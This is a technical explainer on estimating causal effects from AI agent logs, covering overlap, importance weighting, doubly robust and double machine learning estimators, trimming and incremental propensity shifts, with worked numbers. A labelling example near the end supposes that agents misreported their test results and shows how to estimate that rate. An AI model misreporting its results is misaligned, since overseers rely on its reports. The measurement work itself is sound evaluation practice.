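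No choice of labels and features avoids all three problems. Defining behaviours narrowly and controlling for the full history gives a clear treatment and little confounding, but leaves hardly any comparisons. Petersen and colleagues describe the standard remedies for poor overlap as moving away from the original question towards one the data can answer, and they recommend making this trade-off systematically. With agents, the analyst should at least report the estimated propensities for each choice of labels and features considered.

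### Text that reveals its own treatment

Sometimes overlap fails only because the analyst has adjusted for the treatment itself. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. An analyst might adjust for the whole text because the topic may influence both politeness and reply time, but the text also shows whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1.

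Here is an invented set of 200 complaints:

| Topic | Polite emails | Quick replies | Rude emails | Quick replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 70 | 56 (80%) | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Refunds | 30 | 12 (40%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

Politeness adds 10 percentage points within each topic, although the overall gap is 26 points. An analyst who knew that topic was the only confounder could adjust for it. Gui and Veitch address the case where nobody knows which parts of the text matter.

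Their method first trains a language model to predict each email's chance of a quick reply if it is polite and if it is rude. In this example, every password email should get the pair (80%, 70%) and every refund email (40%, 30%). The method then estimates the probability that an email is polite given only its pair. This probability, called the propensity, is 70% for password emails and 30% for refund emails. The pair keeps the information about topic but drops the wording that revealed the tone, which restores overlap. Finally, the method combines the predicted outcomes with the propensities to estimate the effect.

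The estimate describes the emails that were in fact polite. It is a version of the controlled direct effect, since it changes the tone while holding fixed the parts of the text that depend on other properties, such as topic. It relies on three assumptions:

- The text contains every common cause of tone and reply time, and wording that reflects tone alone affects the reply only through the tone the reader perceives.
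- After removing that wording, polite and rude emails still overlap.
- Readers perceive the tone that the writer intended.

An analyst can check the second assumption by looking at the propensities, if the model has learned the pairs accurately. The first is harder to check because the model has to predict how readers would respond if a polite email were rude, and no polite email in the data is labelled "rude". It must learn this from rude emails with similar content, which works only if it ignores the words that make an email polite or rude.

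Gui and Veitch compared their method with a simpler one that uses only the predicted outcomes. They found that the simpler method was substantially biased and that its confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect.

The same mistake is possible with agents. Suppose an analyst wants to know how expressing doubt affects a run, and adjusts for everything in the log, including the step where the agent wrote "I am not sure". Including that step makes the doubt perfectly predictable. Adjusting only for what came before it removes this problem. But if the agent always expresses doubt after such a history, the violation is real, because there are no runs with that history in which the agent didn't express doubt, and no way of summarising the text can supply them.

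Gui and Veitch's method might help to separate doubt from other properties of the same step, but its first assumption is questionable in this case. "I am not sure the bug is in the parser" expresses doubt and names a possible location for the bug in the same words, and the agent will later reread the whole sentence. An estimate that holds the named location fixed would leave out any effect that doubt has by making the agent suspect a different part of the code.

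In other studies the text is only a source of confounders. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) gives the example of doctors' notes, which may record that a patient is confused or refuses treatment when the structured record does not. Only a few words in a long note may matter, and the rest can make the treatment look more predictable than it was.

Zhang and Cai simulated a case in which one hidden variable influenced the treatment and overlap held by design. The analyst did not see this variable, only many noisy proxies for it. The estimated propensities clustered near 0 and 1, and more of them fell outside the range 0.03 to 0.97 as the number of proxies grew. They call this an "observational-level" violation. The effect is still identifiable in principle, but the weights become unstable.

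Their remedy selects a small set of tokens from each text and adjusts only for those. To reduce the risk of discarding confounders, they compare the errors from predicting the treatment with the selected tokens to the errors from predicting the outcome. If the errors are related, the selection has probably left out something important, but unrelated errors don't prove that the selection is sufficient. The comparison also assumes that random variation in the outcome is independent of the treatment and the text, which suits continuous outcomes better than an agent's pass or fail. In their experiments on partly simulated data, the method made estimates more accurate and more stable.

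Replaying an agent from the same point can distinguish this statistical illusion from a real lack of alternatives. If a classifier trained on logs gives testing a propensity of 99%, but the agent tests in only 60 of 100 restarts from that point, the classifier is wrong and runs with and without testing can be compared. If the agent tests in all 100, a better selection of tokens won't provide that comparison.

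### Twenty choices in a row

Overlap at every step does not guarantee overlap for a whole run. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices per run, such as whether to test or edit, and its log contains 10,000 runs in which it chose each option half the time. The developer wants to know how often the agent would succeed under a new policy that chooses to test 90% of the time.

The standard method, importance weighting, gives each logged run a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each choice to test multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each choice to edit multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated success rate is the average of weight × outcome. This estimate is unbiased because every sequence of choices had some chance of appearing in the log.

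The weights are very unequal. A typical logged run tests 10 times out of 20 and has a weight of 1.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00004. A run with 18 tests has a weight of about 1,574. Under the new policy, 68% of runs would contain at least 18 tests, but only about 2 of the 10,000 logged runs do, so the evidence for most of what the new policy would do comes from those two runs.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted runs. Since the average weight is 1, it is roughly

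n / E[w²],

where n is the number of runs and w is the weight. For one choice, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. The choices in this example are independent, so for 20 of them it is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800.

| Choices that the new policy changes | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 843 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 |

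With 20 choices, the 10,000 runs provide about as much information as half a run from the new policy. Collecting enough runs is impractical, since an effective sample of 100 would require nearly 2 million runs with 20 choices and about 39 billion with 40, a normal length for a coding run.

A smaller change is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy tests 60% of the time instead of 90%, the mean squared weight over 20 choices is 1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.2, and the effective sample size is about 4,600. Raising the probability of testing from 50% to 90% at a single step leaves an effective sample size of about 6,100. Some estimators therefore evaluate only modest changes to the agent's current behaviour. Others also model the outcome, which can reduce the variance if the model is good.

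The problem is often worse than in this example because agents rarely split their choices evenly. If the logged agent tested only 10% of the time at each step, the mean squared weight for one choice would be 0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9 ≈ 8.1. Five choices would reduce 10,000 runs to an effective sample of about 0.3.

Analysts usually calculate the effective sample size from the weights in their own data, as (Σw)²/Σw². This version can never fall below 1, and it can be high even when overlap is very poor. If the log contains none of the rare runs that would have received huge weights, the remaining weights are more equal and the figure goes up. In the 20-choice example, there is about a 13% chance that 10,000 runs include none with 18 or more tests. The developer should therefore also check that the average weight is close to 1, and compare the number of tests in the logged runs with the number the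 new policy would produce.

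## Doubly robust estimation on agent logs

Importance weighting uses only the probabilities of the agent's actions, not the log's information about which tasks are hard and which runs were already going badly. A doubly robust estimator uses both, combining a model of how likely the behaviour was with a model of how the run was likely to end. Given enough data, it is accurate if either model is right.

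### Combining two estimates

This example reuses the 1,000 logged runs, in which agents tested first on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and assumes for now that difficulty is the only confounder. The goal is to estimate E[Y(1)], the success rate if every run had tested first.

Outcome regression predicts how each run would end if the agent tested first, including the runs in which it did not. The predictions are 90% for easy tasks and 40% for hard ones, so the average over all runs is 65%. This is the same as standardisation when there are two levels of difficulty, but with long histories the analyst would need a statistical model to make the predictions.

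Inverse-propensity weighting takes the runs that tested first and, without predicting any outcomes, counts each one 1/e times, where e is its propensity. The 400 easy runs count 1.25 times each and the 100 hard runs count five times each, so each group represents 500 runs. The estimate is (360 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 65%.

Either method fails if its model is wrong. A regression that ignores difficulty predicts 80% for every run, and weighting with a propensity of 0.5 for every run also gives 80%.

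The augmented estimator joins the two:

μ̂₁ = (1/n) Σ [ m̂₁(Lᵢ) + (Aᵢ / ê(Lᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m̂₁(Lᵢ)) ].

Here m̂₁ is the predicted success rate after testing first, ê is the estimated propensity, and Aᵢ is 1 if run i tested first and 0 otherwise. The first term is the regression estimate. The second term weights the regression's errors on the runs that tested first so that they represent all runs. The corresponding formula for E[Y(0)] uses the other runs and 1 − ê.

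| Outcome model | Propensity model | If every run tested first | If no run did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores difficulty | Correct (0.8 and 0.2) | 65% | 60% |
| Correct | Wrong (0.5 for all) | 65% | 60% |
| Ignores difficulty | Wrong (0.5 for all) | 80% | 45% |

In the top row, the regression predicts an 80% success rate for both easy and hard runs. Among the runs that tested first, it predicts 320 successes in the 400 easy runs, 40 too few, and 80 in the 100 hard runs, 40 too many. The weighted correction is 1.25 × 40 − 5 × 40 = −150 successes per 1,000 runs, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 65%. In the middle row, the regression's errors average zero at each level of difficulty, so the weights don't matter. In the bottom row, every error has a weight of 2, so the errors cancel and the estimate stays at 80%.

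The general proof is short. Fix a level of difficulty, and let m and e be the true success rate and propensity there. A share e of the runs tested first, and their average error is m − m̂. The expression in square brackets therefore averages m̂ + (e/ê)(m − m̂). Subtracting the true value m leaves

bias = (m̂ − m)(ê − e) / ê,

which is zero if either m̂ = m or ê = e.

Because the two models' errors multiply, the estimator can also do well when both models are slightly wrong. Suppose that, for easy tasks, the outcome model predicts a success rate of 85% instead of 90%, and the propensity model gives 0.7 instead of 0.8. Regression alone is then 5 percentage points too low, and weighting alone gives an impossible success rate of 103%. The augmented estimate is off by only 0.05 × 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.7 percentage points.

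None of this corrects for a confounder that is missing from the log. In the version of the example where the runs came from a strong and a weak model and nobody recorded which model produced each run, the estimated effect would still be 5 points when the true effect is zero.

### When both models are slightly wrong

Dividing by ê can also make the estimate much worse. Suppose the true propensity is 2%, the estimated propensity is 0.5%, and the outcome model predicts a success rate 5 points too high. The correction is then four times too large, so it lowers the estimated success rate by 20 points instead of 5. This leaves the estimate 15 points too low, three times the original error.

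Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated this problem. They estimated an average whose true value was 210 when half of the outcomes were missing, and gave the analyst distorted versions of the variables that mattered. Both resulting models looked sound. The regression explained 81% of the variation in one sample, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) over 1,000 simulated samples with both models wrong:

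| Method | 200 people per sample | 1,000 people per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting alone | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Augmented estimator | 13.0 | 157.2 |

More data made the augmented estimator worse, because larger samples were more likely to include someone with a very large weight. Even its median error, which a few extreme samples barely affect, was 5.3 with 1,000 people, compared with 1.2 for regression. Of the other doubly robust formulas that Kang and Schafer tried, several were more stable and one was far less stable, but none beat plain regression when both models were wrong. No true propensity in the simulation was zero, so positivity held.

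The result depends on a fairly good outcome model and some very small propensities. In an analysis of clinical trial dropout that Kang and Schafer mention, the outcome models were weaker, no estimated propensity was below 0.07, and a doubly robust method did slightly better than the competing method. Analysts of agent logs should therefore check the smallest estimated propensities before relying on the method, and report the regression estimate alongside the augmented estimate. A large gap between the two suggests that at least one model is wrong.

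*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix tool in which one AI agent runs doubly robust analyses and another reviews them. The paper tests the tool on LaLonde's job-training data, in which the true effect is a gain of $1,794 in yearly earnings. When the trainees were compared with people from either of two surveys, the raw difference made training appear to reduce earnings, by $15,205 with the first survey and $8,498 with the second. In repeated tests on disguised versions of the data, the tool's median error was 52% of the true effect with the first survey and 19% with the second. These errors are much smaller than those of the raw comparisons, but 52% is still too large for most decisions. The reviewing agent withheld approval in 19 of the 20 tests with the first survey because overlap was so poor.

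### Machine learning and cross-fitting

Agent histories are too complicated for a simple regression, so analysts will usually want machine learning for both models. These methods simplify what they learn to avoid fitting noise, which biases their predictions. If an analyst puts those predictions straight into a regression estimate, the bias can be larger than the sampling error, making the confidence interval misleading.

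Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) developed double machine learning in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. One of its two ingredients is a formula like the augmented estimator, in which the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. With 10,000 runs, sampling error is around 1 percentage point. If each model is off by 10 points, the product of their errors is also about 1 point, before dividing by the propensity. The bias becomes negligible in large samples if both models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is a much slower rate than the n^(−1/2) at which sampling error shrinks. Many machine-learning methods can achieve this when the pattern they must learn is simple enough.

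The other ingredient is cross-fitting, which deals with overfitting. A flexible model can memorise how each run in its training data ended. Its errors on those runs are then close to zero, so the correction nearly disappears even if the model would predict new runs badly. To prevent this, the analyst divides the runs into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them and applies the formula to the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the results.

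*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with 10,000 repetitions that shows how much augmentation and cross-fitting each contribute. The augmented estimator had a bias of 142 without cross-fitting and 47 with it, compared with typical variation in the estimates of about 620. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91.1% of the time without cross-fitting and 94.5% with it. Regression alone had a bias of 595 even with cross-fitting, and its intervals contained the true value only 83.4% of the time.

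All agent runs on the same task should normally go into the same part. The method assumes that the held-out runs are independent of the training runs, but two attempts at the same bug tend to succeed or fail together.

### When the propensity belongs to a language model

Software can sometimes report the probability a language model gave each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor would have prescribed a drug, but survey statisticians have long known each household's chance of selection because they set it. Kang and Schafer note that in surveys the augmented estimator is called robust rather than doubly robust, since only the outcome model can be wrong.

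An analyst who summarises the history with a few features leaves out details that may confound the comparison. Known propensities would solve this problem. If ê is the model's true probability of taking the action given its full context, the proof holds for any outcome model, even one that uses only the number of errors so far. A crude summary then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

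A better outcome model still helps, because it leaves smaller errors for the weights to magnify. In the 1,000-run example with true propensities, the estimate of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points with weighting alone and 2.7 points when a correct outcome model is added. Weighting alone would need about 1,590 runs to reach 2.7 points.

Some training methods already use a language model's probabilities this way. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) train models on human choices between pairs of responses. Their estimator combines a model of people's preferences with the probability that the original model would have written each response, and is consistent if either is correct. The theory requires the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's to be finite for every response. In practice they also cap large ratios, which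 reduces variance but adds some bias.

Questions about behaviours need a different probability. The propensity of "runs a test" is

e(h) = Σ π(a | h), summed over every text a that counts as running a test,

where h is the history and π(a | h) is the model's probability of writing a. There are far too many such texts to list. A classifier trained on logs can estimate the sum, but its mistakes bring back the danger of two slightly wrong models.

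A developer who still has the model can instead redraw the step from the same history many times and count how often it runs a test. Each redraw takes only one model response, much less compute than replaying the rest of the task, which is unnecessary because the log already contains the outcome of the original run. With 100 redraws, the estimate of a true propensity of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A true propensity of 1% is much harder to estimate, since there is a 37% chance that no redraw will run a test, and the weight would then require dividing by zero.

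The developer can avoid that division by redrawing until the behaviour appears and using the number of attempts as the weight. This takes exactly 1/e attempts on average, so the weight is unbiased, but it is noisy. Rare behaviours still need many attempts, about 100 for each run that shows the behaviour if its propensity is 1%, but their propensities can at least be measured.

### Doubly robust estimates for long runs

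Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator to sequences of actions. Their aim is to predict how well a new policy would do from runs that an old policy produced. For an agent that receives a single grade Y at the end, the calculation starts from D = Y after the last step and works backwards:

D_t = V̂(h_t) + ρ_t × (D_(t+1) − Q̂(h_t, a_t)).

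Here ρ_t is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Q̂ predicts the outcome if the agent takes that action and then follows the new policy. V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the actions the new policy might take. The new policy's estimated success rate is the average of D₁ over all runs. Setting Q̂ and V̂ to zero reduces the formula to importance weighting.

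The agent opens the right or wrong file with equal probability, then tests or edits with equal probability. The developer wants to know how often it would succeed if it tested 90% of the time. The true answer is 67%. In one run, the agent opened the wrong file, edited straight away and failed. We assume Q̂ is correct.

- At the second choice, V̂ is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%, and ρ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. So D₂ = 0.46 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.10) = 0.44.
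- At the first choice, the new policy is the same as the old one, so ρ is 1. V̂ is 67%, and Q̂ for opening the wrong file is 46%. So D₁ = 0.67 + (0.44 − 0.46) = 0.65.

Importance weighting would score this run as 0 and a similar run that tested and succeeded as 1.8. The doubly robust scores are 0.65 and 1.57, which are closer to the true average. Over all possible runs, the variance of the scores falls from 0.69 to 0.28, so importance weighting would need about 2.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

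Longer runs show the limits of this improvement. Jiang and Li prove that when the state is the entire history, as it is for an agent, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one run is at least

Σ E[ρ²_(1:t−1) × Var_t(V(h_t))].

The first factor is the squared product of all the ratios before step t. The second is the uncertainty about the final outcome that the environment's response resolves at step t. The squared weights remain even if Q̂ is perfect.

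In the example with 20 two-way choices, the mean squared weight was about 19,800. Suppose every run still has an 80% chance of success after all 20 choices, whatever they were. With 10,000 runs, importance weighting has a standard error of 126 percentage points. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect Q̂ reduces this to 56 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful. The doubly robust estimator's error is smaller if the environment determines the outcome early, before the weights have grown.

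In principle, the bound is less severe when the agent's computer always returns the same output for the same actions. The actions then determine the outcome, so a perfect Q̂ would reduce the variance on a given task to zero. But that Q̂ would have to predict the contents of files the agent never opened and the results of tests it never ran. Any realistic Q̂ makes errors, and the squared weights magnify those too.

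A more basic problem arises when an action never occurs on some kind of task. Suppose the agents in the 1,000-run example had tested first on all 500 easy tasks, so that every run without testing was on a hard task. One outcome model predicts a 35% success rate without testing, on easy and hard tasks alike. Another, in which testing adds 5 points on every task, predicts 85% without testing on easy tasks. Both fit the recorded runs equally well. The correction can't distinguish between them, because there are no easy runs without testing on which to measure an error. The estimated effect of testing is 30 points with the first model and 5 points with the second. Where overlap is missing, the doubly robust estimate depends entirely on the outcome regression, and its confidence interval doesn't show this.

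Jiang and Li's tests had much better overlap. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a program drives an underpowered car up a hill, the old policy chose among three actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps. The doubly robust estimator was more accurate than importance weighting for all four new policies. An agent that nearly always searches after an error message leaves far fewer examples of other actions for the method to use.

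They also warn that neither the new policy nor Q̂ should depend on the runs used for the final estimate. A developer who reads 1,000 runs, writes a new instruction to prevent the failures in them, and then evaluates the instruction on the same 1,000 runs will tend to overestimate its benefit. The developer can avoid this by holding back part of the log for the evaluation.

### A test on logged chatbot responses

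Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested these methods on real language-model output in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and collected responses from five configurations. The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger model, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. A cheap model judged every response, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the scores treated as correct.

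They compared 13 estimators by how often each ranked a pair of configurations correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. Each figure is an average over 1,250 trials with different numbers of prompts and GPT-5 labels.

| Method | New responses needed? | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | No | 38% |
| Importance weighting with smoothed weights | No | 47% |
| Doubly robust, unsmoothed weights | Yes | 78% |
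| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | Yes | 94.1% |
| Corrected judge scores only | Yes | 94.4% |

The two methods that relied on the baseline's logged responses did worse than guessing. The doubly robust methods look much better, but they also used new responses from each configuration. The best of them did no better than scoring those new responses without using the weights. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best, and concluded that the weighted part added noise.

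The smoothing made the weights more equal by tying them to the judge's scores. It raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the logged responses to over 80%, but the rankings barely improved:

| Configuration | Effective sample size before smoothing | After smoothing | Logged responses typical of this configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
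| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The last column directly measures overlap, defined so that 90% of a configuration's own responses count as typical. Only 19% of the baseline's responses resembled the larger model's, and equalising the weights could not add the missing kinds of response.

The reported token probabilities were also unreliable, as the row for the new random seed shows. The model and prompt were identical to the baseline, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%. Small errors in token probabilities compound over a long text. If each of 500 tokens has a probability that is 1% too high, the probability of the whole text is 145 times too high. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let users look up the probability of a given text under their chat models, and Landesberg and Narayan found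 only one reliable provider for open models.

It is unclear how much of the failure came from faulty probabilities and how much from poor overlap. Both problems should be worse for agents, since the failure was on single responses and an agent may write dozens in a run. A developer who wants to compare two versions of an agent should normally run both.

### Choosing which outputs people label

The successful method in that study also contains a doubly robust estimator, applied to a different gap in the data. The cheap judge scored every response, while only some had a score from GPT-5. "Received an expensive label" takes the place of "tested first", and the chance of receiving one is the propensity:

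θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ f̂(Sᵢ) + (Rᵢ / eᵢ) × (Yᵢ − f̂(Sᵢ)) ].

Here f̂(S) is the label predicted from the judge's score S, R is 1 if the item received a label, Y is that label, and e is the probability of receiving one, which the person running the evaluation chooses. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, confidence intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value. With this correction and an allowance for uncertainty in f̂, about 95% of the intervals did.

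Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, study the harder case in which evaluators don't control who provides ratings. Human raters may differ from the people who will use a system, and may skip upsetting content. The estimator averages predicted human ratings over the outputs and raters of interest, then corrects that average using reweighted prediction errors from the ratings people did give. The predictions are based partly on ratings from a language model told to answer as a person of a given age, race or other background.

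They tested it on invented data, on 1,000 conversations from a dataset called PRISM with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters, and on 300 conversations from DICES, a dataset with real human ratings of harm. They varied how unrepresentative the ratings were and how many raters dropped out. The table gives the share of nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average:

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
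|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighted human ratings only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Best method that assumes ratings are missing at random | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in how they estimate the weights. On the real human ratings, coverage was 32% with one method and 86% with the other. Estimating weights from text is difficult even in this favourable setting, which is a good reason to set them in advance.

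Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 agent runs and wants to know how often the agent misreported its test results. A language-model judge flags 1,000 runs. The evaluator randomly picks 300 of the flagged runs and 300 of the other 9,000 for people to read, so the propensities are 0.3 and 1/30. The readers confirm 180 of the flagged cases and find 3 that the judge missed. Taking the judge's flags as f̂, the estimate is

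10% + [(180 − 300)/0.3 + 3 × 30] / 10,000 = 6.9%.

The standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 if people had read 600 runs picked at random from the whole set. A worse judge would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it. Overlap is guaranteed because every run had a known chance of selection. Reading only the flagged runs would have violated overlap, and no formula could then have corrected for the cases the judge missed.

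Reviewers may not finish their work, as happened with raters in the datasets Guerdan and colleagues used. One of these, DICES, excluded 15% of its raters for failing attention checks. The evaluator then has to estimate the chance of completion and multiply it by the chance of selection. The labels should also come from every version of the agent being compared. When Landesberg and Narayan applied a correction learned from the baseline to the unhelpful configuration, the result overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking 50 to 200 labels for each configuration.

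The method suits agents better in this use than in attributing success or failure to a step. Whether someone reads a run is a single decision, which the evaluator can make at random. What an agent writes at step 12 is one of many decisions, and its probability depends on everything before it and is often close to zero. The evaluator can also pay to have an unread run labelled later, whereas the log contains no outcome for a test the agent never ran. Finally, reading a finished run can't change how it ended, so there is no doubt about which version of the treatment occurred.

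Labelling can establish that 6.9% of runs contained a false report, but not what led the agent to make one. To investigate the cause, the evaluator could randomly assign each run one of two instructions and have people label a sample from each group. The evaluator would then know the propensities for both the instruction and the label.

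## Effects that can still be estimated when overlap is poor

When a log lacks the runs needed for a comparison, statisticians usually estimate a narrower effect that the data can support. This estimate can be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for the average effect over all runs.

### Keeping the runs that could have gone either way

Suppose an agent has reached a point in 1,000 runs where it either runs a test next or does something else:

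| Situation | Runs | Chance of testing | True effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzling error message | 200 | 50% | +20 points |
| Edit just finished | 400 | 98% | +5 points |
| Obvious typo to correct | 400 | 2% | 0 |

The average effect is 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. Any estimate of it will be noisy, because only about eight runs in the second row skip the test and only about eight in the third row include one.

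Trimming the runs with extreme propensities shrinks the sample but can make the estimate more precise, because those runs contributed most of the noise. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) works out which runs to drop for the greatest precision, and shows that keeping propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 is a good approximation in a wide range of cases. Here, that rule keeps the 200 runs with a puzzling error message.

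Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, avoid a sharp cutoff by weighting each run by the probability of the choice the agent did not make. Among the original 1,000 runs on easy and hard tasks, the 400 easy runs where the agent tested first get a weight of 0.2 each, and the 100 hard ones get 0.8, so each group counts as 80 runs. The runs where the agent did not test first also count as 80 easy and 80 hard, so the two sides are comparable. No weight can exceed 1, whereas inverse-propensity weighting gives a weight of 50 to a run where the agent's behaviour had a 2% probability.

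The methods give very different results when applied to the table above. The standard errors are calculated assuming that outcomes vary as much as they do at a 50% success rate.

| Method | Effect | Standard error | Runs that the effect describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all runs | 6 points | 10 points | All 1,000 |
| Trimming | 20 points | 7 points | The 200 with a puzzling error |
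| Overlap weights | 16 points | 6 points | Mostly those 200, which get 76% of the weight |

If a developer ordered the agent to test at this point in every run, the success rate would rise by only about 2 points, not 20, because half of the puzzled agents and nearly all of those that have just made an edit already test.

In *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), an earlier draft of their paper, Crump and colleagues applied their method to LaLonde's job-training data and dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people, most of whom were very unlike the trainees. They argue that a precise answer about some people can be more useful than an imprecise answer about everyone, for instance when asking whether a drug harms anybody. The rule for dropping people doesn't depend on their outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to select a favourable result.

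Trimmed estimates are a poor basis for comparing two models. If a newer model tests after 95% of puzzling errors, those 200 runs also fall outside the limits, leaving no runs from which to estimate the effect. If the change in behaviour is smaller, the estimate can still rise or fall even though testing is exactly as useful as before, because the situations in which the new model sometimes tests and sometimes doesn't are different.

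Trying several limits helps show how much the choice matters. Chou and colleagues used their Netflix tool to estimate how trying a new type of entertainment affected whether members kept their subscriptions. Most members had a tiny estimated chance of trying it. The tool's estimate was a quarter of the one the same language model produced with an ordinary regression. Once the tool had dropped members with propensities below 0.5% or above 99.5%, stricter limits made little difference. In the example above, by contrast, the estimate would rise from 6 to 20 points, a sign that the effect varies between situations.

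### Shifting the odds of a behaviour

Developers often want an agent to do something more often, without requiring it in every run. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, estimates the effect of this kind of change. If π is the current propensity, the new one is

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π),

where δ is the factor by which the odds, π/(1 − π), increase. Doubling the odds of testing first in the original 1,000 runs gives:

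| Tasks | Test first now | With doubled odds | Succeed now | With doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 88.9% | 89% | 89.4% |
| Hard | 20% | 33.3% | 36% | 36.7% |
| All | 50% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |

The gain is small because testing first raises a run's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and only an additional 11% of all runs would test first.

Estimating this effect does not require positivity. If π is 0 or 1, the formula leaves it unchanged, so the analyst does not need outcomes for a choice the agent never makes in that situation. Consistency and exchangeability are still necessary. As δ grows, the new policy approaches "test wherever this agent ever tests". Plotting the success rate against δ shows how it changes across the whole range of policies.

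*Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach as especially useful when treatment is given at many points in time. Ten yes-or-no treatment choices can form 1,024 different sequences, and Kennedy calculates that even a randomised trial would need nearly 12,000 patients for a 99% chance of including every sequence.

Shifting the odds helps with long runs because it limits the importance weights. For one choice, the mean squared weight is at most (1 + δ)²/(4δ), whatever the propensity. With δ = 2 this limit is 1.125, so after 20 choices, 10,000 logged runs have an effective sample size of at least about 950, compared with half a run when the chance of testing rose from 50% to 90%. After 40 choices, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 90. Raising the odds by 20% instead of doubling them would keep it above 7,000.

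Further training can change a model in a similar way. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) describes the shift as an exponential tilt, where each option's probability is multiplied by the exponential of a score and then rescaled. Language models turn scores into probabilities in a similar way. If one token decided whether the agent tests, adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to its score would double the odds of testing at a temperature of 1. A common training method rewards a behaviour and penalises drift from the model's original probabilities. For a single choice with reward r and penalty strength β, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^(r/β).

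Real training and prompts don't change behaviour as uniformly as the formula assumes. An instruction to test more might raise the chance of a test from 2% to 90% after an edit and leave it unchanged after an error. It might also change the mix of tests the agent runs, which the formula assumes is fixed. Kennedy accepts that these effects are often more descriptive than prescriptive.

A developer can check how closely a prompt matches the formula by resampling logged steps with and without the prompt. If the odds change by different factors in different situations, the analysis can use a separate δ for each situation. But if the prompt produces behaviour that the old agent never showed, the log again lacks the runs needed to estimate the effect.

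Other kinds of shift can also go beyond the data. If each agent had run two more tests than it did, the agents that already ran the most would have run more tests than any run in the log contains. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) therefore gives a range of possible effects for such shifts instead of a single estimate.

### Bounds when one option is missing

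Analysts can also estimate a range for the average effect over all runs. The simplest method, which Charles Manski published in 1990, is to assume first that every unobserved outcome was a failure, then that every one was a success. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives this method for yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose agents tested first on all 500 easy tasks and succeeded on 450. On hard tasks, 100 runs tested first, with 40 successes, and 400 did not, with 140 successes. If every run had tested first, the 490 runs that tested first and succeeded would still have succeeded, along with anywhere from none to all of the 400 that did not test first, so the success rate would be between 49% and 89%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 14% and 74% if no run had tested first. The effect of testing first is therefore between 49 − 74 = −25 and 89 − 14 = 75 percentage points.

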